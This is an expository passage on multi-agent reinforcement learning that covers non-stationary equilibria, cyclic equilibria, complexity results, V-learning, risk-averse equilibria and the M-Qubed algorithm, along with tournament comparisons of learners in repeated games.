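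We can construct such a game by changing Player 2's reward from 0 to 0.25 both when Player 1 keeps and when Player 2 sends. For Player 2 to be indifferent, $0.25 + 0.75\,V_2(1)$ must equal 4, so $V_2(1) = 5$ and Player 1 must send with probability 1/2. All eight Q-values stay the same, because the extra 0.25 exactly offsets the lower value of state 1. Setting both rewards to any value strictly between −0.5 and 1 also leaves the Q-values unchanged, while Player 1's equilibrium probability of sending ranges from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

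The two games differ in their state values, and Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that keeping those values alongside the Q-values might solve the problem. In this game it would, because a player that knew $V_2(1)$ was 16/3 and not 5 could solve $4 + 2p = 16/3$ and recover $p = 2/3$. But a max, Nash or maximin target computes a state's value from the Q-values, so the missing information would have to come from somewhere else, such as a record of what the players earn when they are already in equilibrium.

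### What joint max and maximin do

Under joint max, Player 1 assumes that Player 2 will keep because that is best for Player 1. Player 1 values state 2 at 12 and state 1 at 9, so it sends. Player 2 assumes that Player 1 will always send, so it values sending the turn and getting it back above the 4 from keeping, and it sends too. The turn goes back and forth forever. Player 1 receives 0 from state 1 instead of the 9 it expected, while Player 2 receives what it expected.

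Under maximin, Player 1 keeps because it assumes that Player 2 will send the turn straight back, which would make sending worthless. Player 2 also keeps, because it assumes that Player 1 would never return the turn. The table compares the resulting payoffs with the equilibrium payoffs, listing Player 1's first.

| Policies | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint max (both send) | 0, 6.86 | 0, 5.14 |
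| Maximin (both keep) | 4, 0 | 12, 4 |
| Stationary equilibrium | 4, 5.33 | 5.33, 4 |

Neither deterministic pair is an equilibrium. When both send, Player 1 could get 4 from state 1 by switching to keep, and when both keep, it could get 9 by switching to send. Ordinary Q-learners have deterministic greedy policies, so they can't settle on an equilibrium.

From state 1, maximin guarantees Player 1 a payoff of 4, the same as it gets in equilibrium. The equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee this, because if Player 1 sends the turn to Player 2 two thirds of the time and Player 2 always sends it back, Player 1's payoff from state 1 falls to 0.89. Player 2 does worse under maximin, getting nothing from state 1 instead of 5.33.

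### Value iteration and cyclic equilibria

Value iteration is the planning counterpart of Q-learning, for games whose rules are known. It updates every Q-value at once, computes the new state values, and repeats. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration starting from zero in the keep-or-send game never converges to the stationary equilibrium's values, whatever rule selects the equilibrium of each stage game.

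They proposed accepting the cycle as the solution. A cyclic equilibrium is a fixed sequence of policies that the players repeat in order, where no player can gain by deviating at any step. Unlike a strategy such as tit-for-tat, it depends on the time step and not on the players' past actions. With the utilitarian rule, value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium in every NoSDE game after finitely many rounds.

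In the keep-or-send game, starting from zero leads to a cycle of five policies. Value iteration works backwards from the future, so the players use the policies in the reverse of the order in which it produces them:

| Step | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends | Keeps |
| 2 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 3 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 4 | Keeps | Sends |
| 5 | Sends | Sends |

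Play soon settles into a five-turn cycle in which Player 2 keeps for three turns and then sends, and Player 1 immediately sends back. Player 1 is willing to send because three profitable turns follow, and Player 2 is willing to send on the fourth turn because it receives 3 when Player 1 sends back. Over the cycle, Player 1 earns 9 and Player 2 earns 6, or 1.8 and 1.2 per turn. In the stationary equilibrium they average only 1.21 and 1.13 per turn in the long run, so the shared clock makes both players better off in this game.

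The clock can become impractical, though. In a 2006 talk, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich described a similar game in which each player can quit or send. Quitting ends the game, and both players prefer that the second player quit. The first player can get 1 by quitting or wait to get 2 if the second player quits, so the cycle lasts roughly as long as discounting takes to halve a reward. The cycle has 4 policies at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 at 0.9 and 693,149 at 0.999999.

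### How often random games cycle

To see whether such games are rare, Zinkevich and colleagues generated 36,000 turn-taking games with two to five states and two to ten actions. Rewards were random whole numbers from 0 to 99, transitions were deterministic, and the discount factor was again 3/4. They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds on each game.

Value iteration usually converged to a stationary equilibrium. Of the games where it didn't, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and these made up as many as 5% of all games. The rest had such an equilibrium, but value iteration did not converge to it. In 99.99% of all games, it ended in a cycle of at most 100 policies.

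Games with simultaneous moves were harder, and failures became more common as the number of states grew. The researchers tried eight update rules, including joint max, maximin, Nash and several correlated rules. In 26% of games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian correlated rule still found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. Each setting had only 100 games, and random rewards may not resemble those of real tasks, but cycling is clearly not confined to a specially constructed example.

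### Stationary equilibria are hard to compute

Anyone who knows the rules of the keep-or-send game can solve it with two equations. In larger games, knowing the rules may not be enough. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that finding a stationary equilibrium, even an approximate one, is PPAD-hard when two players take turns and the discount factor is 1/2. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game.

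Their proof turns a circuit into a game. Each variable in the circuit becomes a state, and its value is the probability that the player in control there picks one of two actions. The rewards and transitions give the players a reason to deviate unless these probabilities satisfy the circuit's constraints. Anyone who could find equilibria quickly could therefore solve the circuits quickly. The keep-or-send game works similarly on a small scale, since each player's incentives fix the other's probability.

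The result also covers coarse correlated equilibria, the weaker kind in which agents decide whether to follow their instructions before hearing them. These are easy to find in a matrix game, but they don't help in a turn-taking game, because only one player chooses at a time and so there are no simultaneous choices to correlate.

Later work looked for easier classes of games, but mostly found that the problem stays hard. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) studies games in which many players interact in pairs and all payoffs sum to zero. Stationary equilibria are still hard to find in these games unless the network is a star, with every connection joining the central player to one other player. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows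 that the problem is hard even if one player controls every transition, provided that both players affect the rewards. The problem becomes easy if the controller does not affect the rewards.

These are worst-case results, so a particular game may still be easy to solve. But they rule out an efficient method that works for every general-sum game, unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

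### Policies that change with time

Most of the difficulty disappears if policies may depend on the turn number. At a discount of 3/4, rewards after the first 17 turns carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the players can treat the game as ending there. They solve the last turn first, then the one before it, and so on. At each turn the later values are already fixed, so they don't depend on the policy being chosen. Value iteration already does this calculation. Its policies don't converge to a stationary equilibrium, but played in reverse order, they form an equilibrium of the game with a fixed number of turns.

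As Daskalakis and colleagues point out, working backwards from the last turn finds time-dependent correlated equilibria efficiently when the rules are known. This is dynamic programming, so Garrido-Merchán goes too far in concluding from the 2005 and 2022 results that dynamic programming has no counterpart in general-sum Markov games and that these equilibria must come from online learning instead.

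Learning is needed when the rules are unknown. V-learning, from Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, does without Q-values altogether. Each agent stores one value $V_h(s)$ for each state $s$ and turn $h$. After receiving reward $r$ and moving to $s'$, it makes the update

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V_h(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta\,\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a bonus for exploration that shrinks with experience. The target contains no maximum, minimum or equilibrium. Apart from the bonus, it estimates what the agent has been earning against the others' changing behaviour.

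Without Q-values, the agent chooses its actions by running a separate bandit algorithm at each state and turn. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among actions using only the payoffs of the ones it has chosen, so the agent never has to observe other agents' actions. The algorithm has to keep regret low even if an adversary sets the payoffs, which lets the agent cope with others who are also learning.

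With ten agents and ten actions each, a joint-action table needs ten billion entries per state and turn, while a V-learner needs one value and ten action probabilities. The number of episodes a V-learner needs to find a coarse correlated equilibrium depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, not on the number of agents. That number also grows with the fifth power of the episode length, so doubling the length can require 32 times as many episodes.

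The finished policy is awkward to use because it is a mixture of policies from training. At each turn, the agents draw at random which earlier episode's policy to follow. They need a shared random seed to draw the same one, and their actions depend on earlier draws as well as the current state. Daskalakis and colleagues built an algorithm whose policy depends only on the state and turn number, but its bound grows with the tenth power of the episode length.

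If all the agents follow a coarse correlated equilibrium, each earns at least its security level, since otherwise it would gain by switching to its maximin policy. But in general-sum games, V-learning doesn't guarantee an agent its security level if another agent deviates from the equilibrium after training.

### Learners that reach two thirds

The 2005 theorem rules out methods that derive a policy from a Q-table alone, but not methods that also use the history of learning. Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, ran a separate no-regret algorithm in each state and fed it the current Q-values as payoffs. The Q-values moved toward what the players' current policies would earn in the next state.

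In tests of six no-regret algorithms on the keep-or-send game, the average Q-values always converged to the equilibrium values, but only two algorithms had Player 1 send with the equilibrium probability of 2/3 on average. The other four averaged different probabilities, and their current policies kept cycling. These four illustrate the theorem because they learned the equilibrium Q-values without learning the equilibrium policy.

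One of the two successful algorithms was a new version of regret matching that adds up only positive regrets. The other, optimistic multiplicative weights, gives extra weight to the latest payoff, which it uses as a forecast of the next one. Counting the latest payoff twice is enough for the current policy to converge in some simpler games, but here Kash and colleagues had to count it at least three times.

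They have no proof that either algorithm converges in Markov games in general. During training, each player also had access to the other's current policy, which an unfamiliar opponent probably wouldn't provide.

### A target between Nash and maximin

Another approach keeps stationary policies but changes the agents' objectives. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) introduced the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, and *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (February 2026) used it in a learning algorithm for discounted general-sum games.

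Each agent imagines an adversary that replaces the other agent's policy $\pi_{-i}$ with a worse one, $p$, but pays a penalty for moving away from the real policy. In each state, the agent chooses its own probabilities $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$\min_{p}\Big[\sum_{a_i,\,a_{-i}} \pi_i(a_i)\,p(a_{-i})\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,D(p,\pi_{-i})\Big] - \epsilon\,\nu(\pi_i).$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the two policies, and $\tau$ sets how risk-averse the agent is. When $\tau$ is near 0, the adversary must stay close to the real policy, so the agent plays against that policy, as in a Nash equilibrium. If $\tau$ is very large, the adversary can choose almost any policy and the agent plays maximin. The last term, weighted by $\epsilon$, penalises extreme probabilities, so the agent never becomes completely deterministic.

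The bottleneck game, where each agent yields or pushes, shows the effect of $\tau$. Suppose the other agent yields three times in four. Leaving out the $\epsilon$ term and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the two actions are worth:

| Risk aversion $\tau$ | Yield | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (trust the real policy) | 2.50 | 3.00 |
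| 0.1 | 2.46 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited (maximin) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A slightly cautious agent still pushes, while a more cautious one yields.

The $\epsilon$ term handles ties. When two actions have equal Q-values, a small change in one value shifts the action probabilities slightly instead of switching the choice completely. If both agents are cautious and random enough, each stage game has exactly one equilibrium, and it changes smoothly with the Q-values. The Q-table then determines the policy, whereas it does not determine the Nash equilibrium policy in the keep-or-send game.

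For two common choices of $D$ and $\nu$, "enough" means that $16\,\epsilon_1\epsilon_2\tau_1\tau_2$ must exceed 1. If both agents have the same settings, $\epsilon\tau$ must exceed 1/4, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 requires a $\tau$ above 1.25. The condition's main advantage over Nash-Q's conditions on every stage game is that it doesn't depend on the game's rewards. But agents must be very random if they trust each other's real policies, or very cautious if they choose precisely. This excludes the region where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are both close to 0 and the result would be close to a Nash equilibrium.

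A unique equilibrium in each stage game doesn't guarantee convergence over many states. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the proof that the update is a contraction also requires a discount factor below a threshold. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* has a similar limit for its own version of the method. The guarantee may therefore not extend to tasks where distant rewards matter a lot.

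At each iteration, the 2026 algorithm moves the agents' policies and their imagined adversaries a small step toward the stage game's equilibrium, rather than solving the game exactly. It then moves the Q-values a much smaller step toward the payoff from those policies. Because the policies move faster, they stay close to the equilibrium for the current Q-values. The algorithm converges if the agents keep visiting every state and every action keeps a minimum probability. Sampling leaves some error when the step size is constant. Smaller steps reduce this error, and suitably shrinking steps bring it to zero.

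When two pursuers chased an evader with a fixed policy, the risk-averse agents averaged a reward of 36.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two widely used methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, averaged 35.5 and 30.2, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 9.5. The risk-averse agents' advantage over MAPPO was therefore mainly in consistency. Some of the paper's experiments used less risk aversion than the theory requires, and the agents still learned more steadily than risk-neutral ones.

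The formula also gives a floor, or lower bound, on an agent's payoff in a single stage game. If $v$ is the minimum in square brackets and the opponent switches to some other policy $p$, the agent earns at least $v - D(p,\pi_{-i})/\tau$. At the bottleneck with $\tau = 1$, $v$ is 2.05 for yielding. If the other agent switches to always pushing, $D$ is 1.39, so the floor is 0.66, and the actual payoff is 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, the floor for pushing is about −11, which is not useful because it is far below the worst payoff in the game. The floor falls as the opponent moves further from the expected policy, whereas the maximin floor stays the same whatever the opponent does.

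To compute $v$, the agent has to know the policy its opponent is expected to play. The 2026 algorithm reads this policy directly during training. Learning by agents that can't see each other's policies is left to future work.

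## Repeated matrix games: an algorithm that mixes max and maximin

An agent that can't read another agent's policy usually can't see its rewards either, so it may not even know what kind of game it is playing. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a matrix game that two agents play over and over. The row agent sees both agents' actions but only its own payoffs:

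| | Other plays c | Other plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a** | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Agent plays b** | 0.0 | 0.7 |

These payoffs fit at least three different games (the row agent's payoff comes first):

| Joint action | Competitive game | Common-interest game | Mixed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| a, d | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| b, c | 0.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.0 |
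| b, d | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6 |

In the competitive game, a sensible opponent always plays c, and the agent can't get more than 0.3. In the common-interest game, the other agent prefers d, and both get 1.0. The mixed game is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, the agent does better with a and the other agent does better with c, which leaves them with 0.3 and 0.4, but both would be better off with b and d.

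The joint max is 1.0 and the maximin value is 0.3 in all three games, because both depend only on the agent's own payoffs. Both targets lead the agent to play a, so neither reaches the 0.7 available in the mixed game. A Nash target requires the other agent's payoffs, which the agent can't see, and the only one-shot equilibrium of the mixed game is worth just 0.3. To get 0.7, the agent has to learn from the other agent's behaviour whether it will compromise, and limit its losses while trying.

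### M-Qubed step by step

Crandall and Goodrich's algorithm for this problem is M-Qubed, short for "Max or Minimax Q-learning". It starts with its own payoff table, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, so it can compute its maximin strategy before the first round.

1. The state is the previous joint action, or the last few. With two actions each and a memory of one round, there are four states and eight Q-values.
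2. Every Q-value starts at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the value of earning the highest payoff forever. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Crandall and Goodrich used, this is 20.
3. The agent looks up its highest Q-value in the current state. If this exceeds $v/(1-\gamma)$, where $v$ is the maximin value of one round, it plays that action. Otherwise it plays its maximin strategy.
4. After each round it moves the Q-value toward the target of Sarsa, an older single-agent method: $r + \gamma \sum_{a}\pi(s',a)\,Q(s',a)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's own current policy.
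5. It keeps a running total of its loss, meaning how far its total payoff lags behind $v$ per round. Once the loss reaches a fixed limit $L$, the agent plays its maximin strategy forever.
6. If it hasn't recently visited a state with a Q-value near the highest in the table, it sometimes acts at random. The probability starts at 4% and declines.

The algorithm uses the Sarsa value target, which averages the next state's Q-values, weighted by the agent's own action probabilities there. Despite the algorithm's name, it uses max and maximin only to choose actions. When the agent randomises, an ordinary Q-learning target would value the next state as if the agent always took the best action. Crandall and Goodrich tested two variants without the loss limit in rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent that knew the agent's action probabilities. The variant with the Q-learning target had less accurate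 Q-values, and the opponent exploited it more often.

Crandall and Goodrich describe steps 3 and 5 as two rules, best response and caution, and let the agent follow the cautious one with probability $(\text{loss}/L)^{10}$. This probability is 0.1% when the loss is half the limit and 35% when it is nine tenths of the limit. As the equations stand, though, this blending has little effect compared with the limit itself, because the cautious rule also picks the highest-valued action until the loss reaches the limit.

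### The security proof and what it allows

The proof has two cases. If the loss never reaches $L$, it is at most $L$. If it does reach $L$, the last round before the switch can overshoot by at most $v$, since no payoff is below 0. From then on the agent plays its maximin strategy and expects to lose nothing more. Either way, the expected average payoff after $t$ rounds is at least

$$v - \frac{L + v}{t},$$

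which approaches $v$ as $t$ grows. As with a fixed maximin policy, the opponent may know the agent's probabilities. Unlike the guarantee of minimax-Q, this one doesn't depend on a correctly learned table.

But the guarantee is useful only in the long run. In two-action games, Crandall and Goodrich's settings put $L$ between 200 and 400. With $L = 300$ and $v = 0.2$, the guaranteed average is 0.199 after 300,000 rounds. After 1,000 rounds it is −0.1, which is uninformative because the payoffs can't be negative. In the rock-paper-scissors test, M-Qubed earned close to nothing at first and took about 3,500 rounds to reach its maximin value of 0.5.

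The proof is of little use to an agent that discounts its rewards. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first 90 rounds carry 99% of the total weight, and an opponent could exploit M-Qubed in all of them. A maximin policy protects an agent's discounted reward from the first round.

The switch is also permanent, so M-Qubed doesn't respond if the partner becomes cooperative later. A run of bad exploratory moves can trigger the switch even against a stationary opponent that M-Qubed could have beaten, so it isn't guaranteed to find a best response. A higher limit makes such a switch less likely but allows larger early losses.

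The first version of the algorithm, in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005), had no loss limit. It used a score to track which rule had been earning more than the maximin value, and its security proof relied on a longer argument about random walks.

### A run in the prisoner's dilemma

In the 2011 version of the game, each agent gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. The maximin strategy is to defect. Crandall and Goodrich choose the learning rate so that the Q-values fall to the maximin level at about the time the losses would reach the limit. For this game, the rate is roughly 0.1.

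Suppose that the agents start as if both had just cooperated, and that they happen to break ties in the same way. The first four rounds are then:

| Previous round | Both now | Payoff | Target | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 0.6 | 19.60 | 20 → 19.96 |
| Both cooperated | Defect | 0.2 | 19.20 | 20 → 19.92 |
| Both defected | Cooperate | 0.6 | 19.56 | 20 → 19.96 |
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 0.6 | 19.56 | 19.96 → 19.92 |

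The Q-values of all actions fall at first, because nothing earns 1 per round. Defection falls further short, so its values drop faster and the agents return to cooperating. A Q-value stops falling only when the agent's actual earnings are enough to sustain it. Mutual defection sustains a value of $0.2/0.05 = 4$, and mutual cooperation sustains 12. Values falling from 20 reach 12 first. An agent could sustain a higher value by exploiting its partner every round, but the partner's values for cooperating would then fall toward 0, and the partner would stop cooperating.

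If the partner always defects, the same optimism lowers M-Qubed's payoff. By a rough calculation, it cooperates about 700 times before its values for cooperating fall below 4, and then defects for good. It loses about 140 in total, which is within the limit.

In the 2005 experiments, which used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, pairs of M-Qubed learners ended up cooperating all the time. They did best with low learning rates and high discount factors. Ordinary Q-learners earned less. Q-learners that kept exploring earned less than those that stopped.

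### When ordinary Q-learners cooperate

High starting values can also lead Q-learners with the own-action max target to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for two agents that remember the previous joint action and share a single Q-table. The memory is essential, because Q-learners without it had no stable cooperative policy in earlier work that they review.

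Take payoffs of 4 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, with a discount factor of 0.9. These starting values satisfy the theorem's conditions:

| Previous round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 15 | 18 |
| Both cooperated | 22 | 25 |

Defecting has the higher value in both rows, and we assume it also does after rounds in which only one agent defected. Without exploration, learning then goes through three phases.

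- Both agents defect every round, and the 18 sinks toward 10, the true value of defecting forever. When it passes 15, they cooperate.
- Having cooperated, they look at the second row and defect, then cooperate again, and so on. The 25 sinks toward 19.5, the value of alternating like this. When it passes 22, cooperating becomes the better action there too.
- They now cooperate every round, and the 22 rises toward 30.

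The resulting policy is called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". It cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round, and defects otherwise. An agent that defects once against Pavlov gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round, when both defect. After that, both cooperate again. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if the discount factor is above 1/2. In general, with $r_{DC}$ for a lone defector's payoff, $r_{CC}$ for mutual cooperation and $r_{DD}$ for mutual defection, the condition is

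$$\gamma > \frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}}.$$

In both versions of M-Qubed's prisoner's dilemma the right-hand side is exactly 1, so no discount factor is high enough. The theorem can't explain why M-Qubed learners cooperate.

The proof relies heavily on the shared table. Without exploration, two agents with one table always act alike after a round in which they acted alike, so states with a lone defector never occur and their values never change. Pavlov's punishment of a lone defector is therefore left over from the initial policy of always defecting.

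Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore a little, provided the learning rate is small. With high probability, these agents reach either Pavlov or the alternating policy of the second phase, which the theorem also counts as cooperative. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, no run with a 20% exploration rate led to cooperation. There is no proof yet for agents with separate tables, but an earlier simulation study found that they switch between several strategies and play Pavlov most of the time.

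Economists see this kind of cooperation as a problem, because two sellers that learn to keep prices high are colluding against their customers. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

### Self-play and the tournaments

To score M-Qubed across different games, Crandall and Goodrich compare an agent's average payoff with two benchmarks. One is its maximin value $v$. The other is its payoff $b$ in the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their maximin values. The "level of compromise" is

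$$\frac{\text{average payoff} - v + 1}{b - v + 1}.$$

A level of 1 means the agent does as well as in the bargaining solution. Two agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma still reach 0.71, so a fairly high level can reflect a poor outcome.

Pairs of M-Qubed learners played ten games for 300,000 rounds each and scored close to 1 in nine of them. The exception was a game in which the agents have to take turns receiving the only positive payoff, which they learned to do once they could remember more than one round. Four other algorithms averaged lower scores over the ten games. In random games with two to five actions, M-Qubed again scored close to 1, although another algorithm matched it statistically in each class of game. Of the changes tested, starting the Q-values at random instead of high lowered M-Qubed's scores most. Removing the maximin strategy made no difference in self-play.

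Crandall and Goodrich then entered M-Qubed in tournaments with 16 other learning algorithms. In the round-robin, which they repeated 50 times, every algorithm played itself and every other algorithm for 300,000 rounds in each of twelve games. In the evolutionary version, all 17 algorithms started with equal shares of a population. In each generation, an algorithm's share grew or shrank in proportion to its average payoff against the current population.

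| Game | M-Qubed's payoff (rank) | Best other algorithm | M-Qubed's share after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.301 (1st) | Sarsa, 0.297 | 1.4% |
| Security game | 0.617 (1st) | Sarsa, 0.607 | 100% |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.600 (1st) | Stochastic fictitious play, 0.570 | 34.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.620 (3rd) | Satisficing learner, 0.679 | 33.4% |
| Chicken | 0.763 (8th) | Satisficing learner, 0.920 | 35.9% |
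| Battle of the sexes | 0.800 (10th) | Hyper-Q, 0.941 | 0% |
| Coordination game | 0.666 (11th) | Fictitious play, 0.938 | 0% |
| All twelve games | 0.616 (1st) | Sarsa, 0.600 | 34.2% |

(Fictitious play takes the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. A satisficing learner repeats an action as long as its payoff meets a gradually adjusting aspiration.)

M-Qubed had the best overall average, but its lead was small. Sarsa came second and the CoLF algorithm third. Like M-Qubed, both use the previous joint action as their state, so memory probably accounts for much of the success. Even the winning score in the prisoner's dilemma was only a quarter of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation. M-Qubed was weakest in games like chicken and the battle of the sexes, where an agent can profit by insisting on its favourite outcome. Crandall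 and Goodrich had already noted in 2005 that smarter agents could "bully" it.

The population shares exaggerate small differences in earnings. If one algorithm earns 1% more than another in every generation, the ratio of its share to the other's grows about 20,000-fold over 1,000 generations. An algorithm with a lead of 0.01 in the security game can therefore end up with 100% of the population.

The same compounding worked against M-Qubed in random constant-sum games, which are equivalent to zero-sum games. M-Qubed had the highest round-robin average in these games (0.532), and its share grew at first. As the weak algorithms died out, it more often met opponents against which it lost a small, bounded amount in every match, and its share fell to zero. The limit on this loss, which explains the fall, grows with the number of actions. With five actions it is between 3,125 and 6,250, or 0.01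 to 0.02 per round when averaged over a whole match. With two actions it is about 0.001 per round, and M-Qubed kept a larger share in two-action games.

In these tournaments, M-Qubed's high starting values mattered more than its maximin strategy. Without the high starting values, it would have held almost none of the population in random common-interest and mixed games. Removing the maximin strategy would have halved its average share in constant-sum games. Crandall and Goodrich had expected the maximin strategy to matter more, but ordinary learning algorithms, unlike an opponent that knows the agent's policy, often failed to exploit an agent without it.

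### An independent comparison

Crandall and Goodrich were testing their own algorithm, M-Qubed, and did not include plain Q-learning or minimax-Q. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) compared eleven algorithms, including both of these but not M-Qubed. The 600 games came from 13 families, with two to ten actions per agent and payoffs between 0 and 1. Every ordered pair of algorithms played every game once, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, of which only the last 10,000 were scored.

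Q-learning had the highest average payoff, 0.714. A more elaborate algorithm that follows the payoff gradient came second with 0.710, not significantly lower. Choosing at random earned 0.480. Q-learning was the best algorithm, or statistically tied for best, in 10 of the 13 families. Most algorithms did worse against copies of themselves than against other algorithms, but Q-learning did better against copies of itself.

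At least one other algorithm earned more than minimax-Q against every opponent. Minimax-Q is designed to secure at least its maximin value, but its average payoff was below that value in 28.9% of matches, compared with 1.8% for Q-learning. Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that it had not learned the payoffs accurately. Cautious play gives an agent little experience of the actions it avoids, and minimax-Q did especially badly against itself and in larger games. M-Qubed doesn't have to learn its payoffs because it knows its payoff table in advance.

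These results are weaker evidence about value targets than they seem, because both algorithms treated the repeated game as having a single state. The value of the next state therefore added the same amount to every entry in the table and couldn't change any ranking. The algorithms differed in how they chose actions. Q-learning took the action with the best recent average, while minimax-Q played the maximin mixture. Littman's challengers beat Q-learning at soccer by training against its frozen policy, but none of the opponents here had trained that way. One opponent always played its part in the equilibrium that gave it the highest payoff, and no other algorithm did significantly better against Q-learning.

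### What should a learner guarantee?

M-Qubed earned the highest average payoff in one study and Q-learning did in another, but an average depends on which opponents and games the researchers chose. Theorists have therefore proposed criteria that a learner should meet against whole classes of opponents.

| Criterion | What the learner must do |
|---|---|
| Rationality | Converge to a best response if the others settle on stationary policies |
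| Convergence | Settle on a stationary policy against a given class of learners, usually copies of itself |
| Targeted optimality | Earn nearly as much as a best response against a chosen class of opponents |
| Compatibility | In self-play, earn nearly the payoff of an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone |
| Safety | Earn nearly its security level against anyone |

Bowling and Veloso proposed the first two criteria. If every agent meets both, play ends in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Neither criterion limits the agent's losses against an opponent that keeps changing.

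Powers and Shoham argue for the other three in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*. Their main example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used above, a learner that treats tit-for-tat as stationary always defects and gets 1 per round, when it could get 3 by always cooperating.

Of these three criteria, safety corresponds roughly to the maximin target and compatibility to the Nash target. Targeted optimality corresponds roughly to own-action max, as long as the state includes everything the opponent's policy depends on. Only safety has been proven for M-Qubed, and its good results in self-play are experimental.

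Targeted optimality needs some limit on the opponent, because an agent sees any complete history only once. Powers and Shoham consider opponents whose actions depend on the last $k$ rounds. This limit alone is not enough. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The learner can only tell which by defecting, and doing so against the second opponent permanently ends its cooperation. Powers and Shoham therefore either exclude such opponents or compare the learner with the best it could still do after exploring.

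Their algorithm, Manipulator, begins by offering a deal that gives both agents more than their security levels, and punishes an opponent that doesn't keep to it. If the offer fails and the opponent fits the bounded-memory model, Manipulator plays a best response. If its average payoff falls below its security level, it plays maximin. It earned more in self-play than any other algorithm they tested, but did less well in strongly adversarial games such as matching pennies, where there is no deal to offer.

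An earlier algorithm of theirs, built in the same way for stationary opponents, was part of Zawadzki and colleagues' comparison. Despite its safety proof, it reached its maximin value in only 68% of matches against fictitious play. Some of these failures may have been within the small margin the proof allows.

Such methods need a lot of exploration, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with memory length. Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, reduce the exploration needed by estimating how much the opponent remembers. Their algorithm, CMLeS, keeps a separate model of the opponent for each memory length up to a maximum. It picks the shortest length beyond which longer models don't predict noticeably better, then learns a best response by treating the game as a single-agent Markov decision process. If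 no length fits, it plays its maximin strategy.

In one test, CMLeS played a three-player prisoner's dilemma against two opponents that defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds. Three agents with two actions each can produce about 33,000 five-round histories, but over a billion ten-round histories. CMLeS allowed for opponents with memories of up to ten rounds. It identified the correct memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally by round 16,000. An older algorithm with similar guarantees had to visit all the ten-round histories first, and was still exploring at random when the test ended.

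Chakraborty and Stone's safety guarantee excludes only an opponent that knows exactly how CMLeS makes its decisions and plans around them. M-Qubed's loss limit covers that opponent too. In self-play, the version of CMLeS they present settles on an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma would meet the convergence criterion by defecting forever.

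## Poker and rock-paper-scissors: the price of leaving the security level

M-Qubed limits how much an agent can lose over a whole match, but the agent still has to decide how to take risks within that limit. To exploit a weak opponent, it has to leave its maximin strategy, which lets a strong opponent exploit it. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much an agent can gain for each unit of risk, and researchers have measured this tradeoff in poker.

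### A trade-off curve for rock-paper-scissors

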